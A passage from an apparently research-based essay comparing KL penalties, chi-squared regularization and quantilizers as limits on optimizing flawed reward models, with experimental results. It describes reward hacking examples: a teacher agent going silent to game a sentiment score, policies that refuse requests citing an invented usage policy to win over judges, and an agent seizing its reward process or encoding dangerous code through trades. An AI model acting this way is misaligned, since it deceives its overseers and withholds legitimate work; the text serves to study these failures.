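The assumptions about cost follow the same order. To bound the expected cost, a density-ratio cap requires only that the average cost be finite, a chi-squared limit requires a finite average squared cost, and a KL limit requires a finite average of an exponential of the cost. A chi-squared limit therefore bounds the average of some heavy-tailed errors that a KL limit doesn't. Kwa and colleagues illustrated their theorem with a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails but a variance of 3. If the order-2 Rényi divergence,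 which is equivalent to a chi-squared limit, is capped at 0.1, the average error can rise by at most 0.56. Neither a KL limit nor a chi-squared limit bounds the average error when its variance is infinite.

The average squared error also makes the chi-squared divergence natural for reward models. Someone who trains a reward model on the reference policy's outputs can hope for a small squared error on those outputs. The average error on a new policy's outputs is then at most the square root of the new policy's average density ratio, times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and the average density ratio is 4, the reward model is off by at most 0.2 on average for the new policy.

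#### The change to the training objective

Huang and colleagues worked with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. DPO turns the exponential formula around. If the policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must be β · ln ratio(y) plus a constant, and the constant cancels when two answers are compared. Training can therefore minimize

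−log σ( β · ln ratio(better answer) − β · ln ratio(worse answer) )

Their method, χPO, replaces ln ratio with ratio + ln ratio and clips the difference to keep it from becoming extreme. Doubling a density ratio from 100 to 200 changes DPO's expression by 0.69 and χPO's by 100.69, before multiplying by β. The same strength of human preference therefore leads to a far smaller shift in probability. They kept the logarithm because a pure chi-squared solution can give some outputs zero probability, as a quantilizer does, and the derivation fails when a probability is zero.

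If rewards span a range R, the ideal χPO policy's density ratios are at most 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, this bound is 21, compared with 485 million under a pure KL penalty. By Taylor's argument, hidden harm of any kind is then on average at most 21 times the reference policy's. This is the closest that the smooth penalties come to her guarantee, but the bound still depends on the range of the reward, unlike a quantilizer's bound of 1/q.

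Huang and colleagues also proved that the amount of comparison data χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it is compared with, not on how well they cover other policies. In one constructed case with n comparisons, χPO's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while DPO's shrinks only as 1/log n, even with the best choice of β. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as much data with χPO, while with DPO it takes the square of the original number of comparisons, for example a million instead of a thousand.

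They then compared the two methods on the summarization data that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The table gives each method's win rate.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At its best setting, DPO did about as well as χPO, and the 0.7-point difference is within the margin of error. With a weak penalty or prolonged training, DPO collapsed and χPO did not. This suggests that the chi-squared term helps when β is badly chosen, but it doesn't show that a well-tuned KL penalty performs worse. The evidence is also limited to one task and to a method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

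The theory also covers a narrower kind of mistake than Taylor's does. It assumes that human choices follow the true reward apart from random noise, so more comparisons always help. Taylor was concerned with harms that may be missing from the score altogether, and more comparisons won't reveal a harm that labelers can't see. The cap of 1 + R/β still applies to such harms, but the results about data do not.

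### What quantilizers have to assume

A defender of the KL penalty can fairly point out that Taylor's guarantee also has conditions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post that extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions, states the main one, which is that the unknown cost must average at most 1 under the reference distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* puts it less formally, asking for a base distribution of outputs that people consider "normal" or "unlikely to lead to doom". The theorem limits a quantilizer's expected cost to 1/q times the reference policy's expected cost. With q = 0.1, the limit is ten times the reference policy's expected cost, which is no reassurance if that cost is already unacceptable, and there is no limit at all if it is infinite.

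Even with this reply, a KL limit requires more than a quantilizer does, since both rely on the same reference policy but the KL limit also needs costs to be light-tailed. If people can show that costs are light-tailed, that knowledge also helps a quantilizer with the same divergence. Flaws in the reference policy, or long series of decisions, can undermine both methods.

Hidden benefits are a harder problem for Taylor's approach. Suppose every ordinary decision has a large side effect that the score ignores, worth +1,000 for half of the decisions and −1,000 for the other half. The reference policy's average side effect is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might happen to keep exactly the harmful half, for an average of −1,000. The cost bound still holds, since the reference policy's expected cost was 500 and the quantilizer's is twice that, but the benefits that offset the harm are gone. MIRI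 acknowledged that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

An analysis on the Alignment Forum worked out when to quantilize. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee. If hidden harm has a known maximum, even a pure maximizer has a guarantee, because it can lose no more than that maximum. Quantilizing is best when hidden effects can be very harmful but not very beneficial, and people seldom cause the harmful ones. The analysis left open whether any real tasks fit this description. For such tasks, doing moderately better than a person would have to be enough, and people's score and example would together have to reflect everything important. Its author thought that settling the question would mainly take experiments.

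Curing cancer probably isn't such a task. One LessWrong commenter observed that a developer who wants an AI to do something people have never managed can't also restrict it to things people are likely to do. The same conflict exists with a KL penalty, but it is easier to overlook because, with a constant β, a rare output can become likely if its reward is high enough.

Some readers also doubt that planning for the worst possible cost is sensible. Another commenter pointed out that someone who knew the distributions of error and true quality could calculate the best percentile of action and always act at that percentile, without randomizing. They added that small mistakes about the error distribution can change the best percentile a great deal. With only 16,000 samples from a reward model, mistakes about the extreme tail are hard to avoid.

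## Whether the reference policy can be trusted over long tasks and repeated training

Quantilizers and KL penalties both depend on the reference policy for their safety. Neither offers much protection if that policy is dangerous, or if it is safe for one decision but not for a thousand in a row.

### Where a safe reference policy could come from

Taylor usually proposed human behaviour as the reference policy, because people make decisions every day and seldom cause disasters. MIRI gave the example of a system told to cure cancer, which could lower the cancer rate by spreading some other fatal illness. If the reference policy gives that plan a very low probability, a quantilizer will rarely choose it, however well it scores.

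RLHF uses a network trained on web text and then on demonstrations as its reference policy. The demonstrations give good reason to trust the network with ordinary requests, but they are little evidence about what it does one time in a million. To be 95% confident that a policy does something less than once per million outputs, a tester would have to draw about three million outputs without seeing it. Web text also includes novels in which villains spread diseases, so a network trained to predict it may not assign a very low probability to such a plan. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn points out a milder problem, which is that a prompt asking for a good person's plan may produce the plan of someone who only thinks they are good.

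A reference policy that imitates people can also be too weak. Taylor's post *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* places the KL penalty and the quantilizer in one family. It describes a person and an AI that can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but by different methods. When the AI imitates the person, it usually gets the puzzle wrong. If the imitation solves one puzzle in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves at most one in 100,000. A KL-penalized policy can solve far more, because it can make a rare output much more likely. For the same reason, there is little guarantee that it solves them as a person would.

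One forum reader asked whether human behaviour is random enough to quantilize, since a very good predictor might predict a person's next action with near certainty. If the predictor gives one action a probability of 99.9%, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 must take that action at least 99% of the time. A KL limit with the same divergence would let the policy do something else about 43% of the time. If the predictor is weaker, the spread in its predictions reflects its uncertainty more than any variety in human behaviour.

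Someone replied that developers could create the variety by predicting what the person would do with the options in a different order, in a slightly warmer room or with a few random words in mind, and then pooling the predictions. The randomness would then come from people, though this method can go wrong too. For example, changing the temperature would distort a decision about whether to wear a jacket. This method also doesn't address the predictor's ignorance, which is the basis of the most serious argument against imitated reference policies.

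### Quantilizing one decision at a time

In a forum post dated September 2015 on LessWrong, Taylor gave an example with two independent games. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The reference policy picks uniformly at random. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 can treat the games separately or as a pair.

If the quantilizer treats the games separately, it picks both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. The reference policy picks both from that range one time in 64, so a harm that occurs only when both numbers are in that range becomes 64 times as likely. If the quantilizer treats the games as a pair, it picks evenly from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. The reference policy picks such a pair one time in eight, so no harm becomes more than 8 times as likely.

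The safer method earns less, and the gap widens with the number of games.

| Number of games | Method | Average reward per game | Largest increase in the chance of a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | separately | 0.938 | 64 times |
| 2 | together | 0.833 | 8 times |
| 100 | separately | 0.938 | about 2 × 10^90 times |
| 100 | together | about 0.55 | 8 times |

The reference policy averages 0.5, so quantilizing all 100 games together gains very little. A KL limit with the same total divergence, 2.08 nats, would do only slightly better, averaging about 0.56. A developer with a long task must therefore accept either a small improvement at each step or a very loose limit on the whole task.

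Quantilizing each decision separately is safe if the total harm is the sum of the harm from each decision. Each decision's expected harm is then at most 8 times the reference policy's, and so is the total. Taylor's stock-trading example shows how this assumption can fail. Every minute, an AI buys or sells one share of Google, and its reference policy is to decide by coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The AI could choose its trades to spell out the source code of a dangerous AI. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the coin toss, but coin tosses would produce the whole sequence only once in 2^1,000,000 attempts.

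Taylor noted that quantilizing each trade independently would not lead to this, because it requires coordination between trades. But a cap on each trade doesn't prevent it. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, gave the same warning about Taylor's bound, saying that if an agent quantilizes each day's trading separately, correlations between days can multiply into something worse.

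Repetition might also let a quantilizer outperform people. One forum proposal has an AI play chess by looking a few moves ahead for a position that its user would judge good and could have reached with some luck. Many such lucky stretches in a row would produce much better play than the user's own. The AI would have no long-range plan, because it would aim only for the user's approval at the end of each stretch. A critic replied that chess programs are so much stronger than people that the person has misjudged many of the moves that both consider good. If so, the proposal's safety would depend on a score that is often wrong, as in RLHF.

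### Divergence per token and divergence per task

A language model makes a decision at every token. Even if no token can become more than twice as likely, a 200-token answer can become 2^200 times as likely. RLHF avoids this particular problem because its penalty adds up the divergences at all the tokens of an answer. In Taylor's two games, the sum is 4.16 nats for separate quantilizing and 2.08 for joint quantilizing, so a KL penalty would penalize separate quantilizing more.

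KL divergence is usually summed over a single answer rather than a whole task. If an agent completes a task in 100 answers, each 10 nats from the reference policy, it has diverged by 1,000 nats in total. Averaging the divergence per token is no better, because a policy can match the reference policy for most of a task and then diverge by the full amount permitted at one critical moment.

Cohen and colleagues therefore measured divergence over an agent's entire remaining lifetime and took the largest value over everything it might observe. This is much stricter than the usual penalty, but they found that it may still fail to restrain a capable agent when the reference policy imitates a trusted person.

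### Close to an imitation, far from the person

Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which limits how far apart two things can be when both are close to a third. So even if an agent is close to an imitator in KL divergence, and the imitator is close to a person, the agent may not be close to the person.

Suppose the person never presses a certain button, the imitator presses it 1% of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero. The person's divergence from the imitator, which training on the person's behaviour reduces, is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes presses the button and the person never does.

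More data would shrink the 1% in familiar situations. But in a new situation the imitator has no data, so it can't rule out much if it reasons carefully. Cohen and colleagues proved how much freedom this gives an optimizer.

The imitator is an ideal predictor called Solomonoff induction. It starts with every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, each written as a program. Each program's initial weight halves with every extra bit of length, and the predictor then updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

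For any program that predicts the person, a slightly longer program can make identical predictions until some event first happens, and then predict that the person will pursue the proxy reward almost optimally. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. Data from before the event can't change that proportion, because the two programs make the same predictions until then.

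The same is true of every program the imitator assigns weight to. So when the event happens, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on programs that predict near-optimal pursuit of the reward. An agent that adopts this policy diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, over the rest of its life. With Δ = 20, that is about 13.9 nats.

Δ is the length of a description of the event, the reward and the target reward level, plus a constant for the search procedure. The instruction to add up rewards is very short. The bound does not contain the length of the task or the amount of training data, and how safely the person behaved makes no difference.

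As data accumulates, the simplest unprecedented event takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. In their example, the simplest new thing that happened to you last month takes longer to describe than the simplest new thing in your second month of life. The agent can imitate the person until an unprecedented event arrives, using none of its permitted divergence while it waits.

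The theorem shows how little a near-optimal policy may need to diverge from the reference policy. This implies danger only if near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as seizing control of the process that issues the reward. Cohen and colleagues find this fairly plausible for a very capable agent acting in the real world. The theorem also concerns Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, so they looked for the same pattern in a real language model.

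### The silent teacher

In one experiment, an agent was trained to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's reference policy. A classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the conversation ended at 256 tokens.

The usual fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, but when the penalty was strong enough to prevent this, the agent never started learning. The researchers therefore built a network that distributes a fixed budget of divergence over each conversation. They trained four agents with a budget of 10 nats, discarding one that had learned too little, and three with a budget of 20 nats.

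An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to send empty turns, and the student replied with empty turns too. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty turns into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. A limit of 10 nats was too low for the teacher to change the spacing or guarantee empty turns, but it still used nearly all 10 nats trying to make them more likely, with moderate success.

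GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Which was better | Which was more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% against 88.7% | 4.0% against 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% against 84.7% | 29.0% against 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% against 82.3% | 14.3% against 85.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±2 to 5 percentage points, so the ranking is clear, at least with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

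A divergence of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always produce a kind of conversation that the reference policy produces only once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent diverged from real people's conversations by more than 10 nats while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral.

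Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversation to 512 tokens while keeping the total budget the same. This halved the divergence allowed per token, but empty turns did not become less frequent. They were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The switch to silence uses up divergence only once, and a longer conversation has more turns after the switch. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total divergence.

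The experiment is good evidence for one part of the theory, that a predictor can give simple, inhuman behaviour enough probability for an optimizer to build on. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing strategies are simple in general, because silence would be a simple strategy whatever the reward. The only harm was a rude teacher, and all seven runs used one small task. Unlike InstructGPT's reference policy, Mixtral had not been trained on demonstrations written to show it how to behave. Such training might greatly increase the KL penalty for silence, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

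On LessWrong, one reader of the paper compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. The reader suggested checking whether an output looks normal at several scales, for instance by judging a summary of a conversation as well as its tokens. A summary of a lesson in which nobody speaks would look odd. But the reader wasn't sure that odd behaviour always produces an improbable summary.

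### A quantilizer with the same imitator

Cohen and colleagues did not test a quantilizer, but their proof applies to one. It shows that no sequence of actions is more than 2^Δ times as likely under the near-optimal policy as under the imitator. A quantilizer caps this density ratio at 1/q, so the near-optimal policy stays within the cap whenever q is 2^−Δ or less.

A quantilizer with a larger q still caps rare plans at a far lower probability than a KL limit that allows the same divergence. But it keeps this advantage only if it chooses a single plan for its whole lifetime. If it quantilizes each decision separately at q = 0.1, six decisions can multiply the probability of a sequence of actions by a million.

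Even a lifetime quantilizer has a guarantee only relative to the imitator. If the person being imitated would never carry out a harmful plan, Taylor's bound relative to that person would rule it out. With q = 0.1, the bound relative to the imitator is ten times the harm the imitator would do, which nobody has measured in an unprecedented situation.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) had already designed one that asks for help when it is uncertain. It keeps a set of models of the person being imitated that are still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

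Suppose there are two plausible models of a trader. The first gives selling a probability of 0.70, holding 0.29 and crashing the market 0.01. The second gives these actions probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0. The imitator sells with probability 0.60, holds with probability 0.29 and never crashes the market. These probabilities add up to 0.89, so the imitator asks a person what to do the other 11% of the time.

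If one of the plausible models is correct, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent's divergence from the person is then no greater than its divergence from the imitator, which fixes the failure in the button example. A quantilizer that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as this imitator does would also stay within that limit relative to the person, so Taylor's bound would apply to the person again.

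Requests for help also become rare, in the sense that the cubes of the probability of asking at each step have a finite sum over all time. But Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute such an imitator, so they reported no experiments. A group of separately trained networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

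Another reader of the paper doubted that the plan suits tasks beyond human ability. They argued that people can judge outcomes in a wider range of situations than they can judge methods, and might rightly reward an AI for curing malaria by steps they would never have taken. Someone else replied that if past rewards are a good guide to rewards in a new situation, past behaviour is probably a good guide to normal behaviour there too. The malaria example shows that imitation can rule out good solutions, but allowing those solutions means relying entirely on a reward that might be wrong.

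Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, dropped the limit on divergence but kept asking for help. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a large negative reward, −L, is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. If even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, it hands control to a trusted mentor. With L = 99, a 3% risk of being stuck at −99 is enough to trigger this, since 0.97 · 1 − 0.03 · 99 = −2. The agent also hands over control at random, less and less often, to learn what its mentors know.

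Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor almost all the time, and that its optimizing part never brings about a sufficiently simple kind of event unless a mentor has already done so. These theorems again concern an ideal agent that no computer could run. The design protects against novelty, but in familiar situations the agent maximizes its reward without restraint, so it can still pursue a familiar goal too hard, as the sandwich robot did.

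### How limits multiply across stages

Developers can train a model in stages and use the result of each stage as the reference policy for the next. Suppose there are three stages, and none makes any output more than 10 times as likely as the stage before. Relative to the original policy, an output can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. A disaster that the original policy caused one time in a million could then happen one time in a thousand, even though no stage exceeded the tenfold limit. For example, if each stage is a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of its reference policy's outputs, and the reward stays the same, the third stage samples from the top 0.1% of the original policy's outputs.

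A KL limit can compound faster, for example if each of three training stages may diverge by 0.1 nats from the one before and each uses its whole allowance to make the same rare output more likely.

| Policy | Chance of the rare output | KL from the previous stage (nats) | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0001% | – | 0 |
| Stage 1 | 1.2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stage 2 | 8.7% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
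| Stage 3 | 24% | 0.1 | 2.7 |

The final divergence is nine times the sum of the three limits. Quantilizers with the same divergence at each stage could make the output at most 1.35 times as likely, because the logarithms of their caps add across stages.

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives the ideal result of staged training for models that answer questions about images. Training moves from easy examples to hard ones, and the reference policy is reset to the current policy after each stage. The rewards of all three stages add up in the final policy's exponent, as they do when training repeats with a single reward. The paper presents the resets as an advantage because they return the measured divergence to zero, so it doesn't accumulate across stages. This may well make training easier, but a reset doesn't bring the policy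 any closer to the original one.

In the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a commenter proposed deliberately feeding the model's own outputs back into its training data. Its output when asked for a pretty good biologist would then gradually improve, and nobody would have to ask for an extraordinary one. The commenter didn't know whether this would be safer. Jermyn thought it somewhat better than asking directly for superhuman work, but he found it quite plausible that a continuous path leads from an average person to a very dangerous model.

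Small steps are easier to defend if people check the policy after each one. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. In each round they collected new preferences about the latest policy's outputs and trained a new reward model. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round but did not disappear. Restarting each round from the supervised model was robust, but it limited how much the policy could improve. Policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

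This favours returning to the original model, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the reference policy. It varied the model from which each round started, and at least one variant changed the reference policy too. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the starting point may have mattered more than the penalty. New preferences also correct the reward model only for the kinds of output that judges see. With 1,000 prompts a round and two answers to each, the judges would almost certainly miss a disaster that happens one time in a million.

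## What experiments show about limiting optimization

If the KL penalty is a form of mild optimization, it should limit the damage that a flawed proxy reward does. To test this, researchers need a measure of true quality that training doesn't optimize. Most experiments use a second, better model as the judge, because it would be expensive to collect enough human judgements to track quality all the way from improvement to decline.

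### A synthetic judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. Then they optimized a language model against each smaller reward model, using PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

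The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

Here a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. In the first formula, an optimizer that continues past the peak loses all its gains when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak; in the second, this happens at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (6 nats), then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000 (10 nats).

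Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could be optimized further against them before the gold score fell. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked. A safe KL limit in this experiment therefore depended much more on the reward model than on the policy.

Some individual cases are odd in ways the averages don't show. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. Best-of-30,000 returned one about a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. The gold model is evidently a proxy too, so these curves show the effect of optimizing an imitation of a judge, but not the effect of any errors the judge itself makes.

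### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues set β to zero in most of their runs. In one group they varied it, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. With a high β, the divergence levelled off. At any given divergence, the penalized policies earned more proxy reward, but the gold scores followed the same curve in all the runs. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalized run early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to training settings.

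The penalty limited optimization, but only by limiting how far the policy diverged from the initial policy. A penalized policy's gold score was no better than that of an unpenalized policy whose training stopped at the same divergence.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts this reading but adds that the higher proxy reward implies a different policy, which may generalize differently. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues found no such reduction, but they warn that their result may depend on their settings, so a higher penalty could still reduce overoptimization under others.

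Later studies have reproduced the rise and fall more consistently than they have found a benefit from the KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with newer models. The researchers trained judges of up to 14 billion parameters to imitate the scores of a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained with judges that scored answers without reasoning first showed the familiar rise and fall in the gold judge's scores. The researchers left out the KL penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance.

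Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring got very high gold scores, but they had learned to cheat the gold judge as well. They refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. One 8-billion-parameter model used this strategy to win about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence that a limit on optimization has worked.

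In other experiments, removing the penalty made policies much worse. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) trained models to combine given numbers into a target number. Without either a KL penalty or a restriction on unlikely tokens, performance under PPO quickly dropped to zero. The reward model gave a score of 3.28 to a solution that reached 22 instead of 24. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also reports that policies did much better with the penalty when trained with an ordinary reward model, but did better without it when the reward model had been fine-tuned to score cautiously.

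These results are consistent with the early-stopping result, because they compare policies after training rather than at equal divergence. Without a penalty or early stopping, training will eventually over-optimize the reward model. But the result with cautious scores suggests that the penalty compensates for errors in the reward model and hurts performance once those errors are smaller.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports this drawback in a summarization test. Raising β kept a 1-billion-parameter policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration. A method that suppressed only the updates for which the reward model seemed unreliable reached a higher gold score. The paper attributes this result to the KL penalty restricting the policy's movement equally in all directions.

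### Trained policies and the ideal policy

PPO can end up far from the ideal policy given by the exponential formula. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same amount of optimization or overoptimization.

Best-of-n only selects among the initial policy's outputs, so its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning repeatedly changes the policy, with each step building on the last, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of those changes increase the divergence without increasing the reward. When the researchers compared the two methods at equal proxy reward, the gold scores were much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different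 methods optimize.

This complicates any comparison with quantilizers, because a policy trained with PPO to a divergence of 10 nats may have optimized its score much less than a quantilizer with the same divergence. Changing the algorithm may not help. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) tested an alternative to PPO on two datasets, and the two algorithms had nearly the same trade-off between reward and divergence.

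A trained policy can also favour different outputs from the ideal policy. With a pass-or-fail reward, the ideal policy does not change the share of cheating among the passing answers to each problem. *Wrong the Same Way* tested whether training also leaves this share unchanged, using a tiny network that multiplied single digits. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers.

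When each problem had its own acceptable wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16% but ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

This happened because one network handled all the problems, so an update on one problem also changed its answers to the others. A wrong answer becomes more likely across problems if it is rewarded on many of them, and less likely if it is rejected on most. Giving every problem its own parameters removed the pattern. The runs show that a bound on the ideal policy's density ratios need not hold for the policy that training produces. They maximized reward without a KL penalty, so they don't show how much a penalty would have helped.

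### Quantilizers that learned from demonstrations

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers directly. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated goal in a way the designer didn't want. Carey collected human demonstrations of three tasks, ranked them by a deliberately flawed proxy reward, and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction q. For comparison, he trained one agent to imitate all the demonstrations and another to maximize the proxy.

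| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

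In Carey's experiments, quantilizers got more true reward than the maximizer in all three tasks. Carey wrote in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines, but it clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper. The results are for q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five runs each, although the method section gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5.

The theory did not predict where quantilization would work. Only Video Pinball satisfied Taylor's condition, because the hidden part of its reward could only be a penalty. Carey proved that if an unmeasured benefit can be as large as c, a quantilizer's guarantee falls by c · (1 − q)/q, or 9c at q = 0.1. Hopper had no limit on such benefits, so it had no guarantee, yet quantilization worked best there. In Hopper, the demonstrations with the most forward lean also happened to be good ones.

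Small samples may explain some of the failures. The top 1% of 380 pinball games gives a network only about four games to imitate. The trained networks only approximate a quantilizer, so Taylor's bound doesn't strictly apply to them.

Carey warned that methods which maximize a weighted sum of reward and imitation can suffer unlimited losses when the reward is wrong, though he did not test a KL penalty. His proof concerns policies that take actions the demonstrators never take. A KL penalty rules out these actions, so the argument against it has to rely on actions that are rare but possible.

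### A bound based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations a base policy encounters. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that earns less true reward than the base policy does. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. But an optimizer learned to block the on-ramps, which let the motorway traffic move faster while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

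They proved that every policy satisfies

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ) / ρ

where ρ is the correlation and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average density ratio minus 1. The bound becomes negative if the policy moves too far for the reward it gains, and a weaker correlation permits less movement.

The theorem also applies to quantilizers. In the earlier example, where proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 gains 0.87 standard deviations of proxy reward at a χ² of 1. If the correlation ρ is 0.8, it must therefore gain at least 0.33 standard deviations of true reward. With q = 0.1 and the same ρ, the proxy gain rises to 1.56, but χ² rises to 9 and the lower bound on the true gain falls to −0.30. The KL solution with the same KL divergence as this second quantilizer has a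 lower bound of −0.66. The theorem doesn't guarantee that either of these two policies improves on the base policy, but it limits the quantilizer to a smaller possible loss. If ρ is below 0.5, no value of q guarantees an improvement in this example.

The divergence in the theorem compares occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. RLHF compares only action probabilities. The difference matters in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that always gave slightly less insulin than the base policy stayed close to it in its actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward across tasks with many steps.

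They then trained policies in five environments, running each setting five times. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength, and higher numbers are better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
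| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

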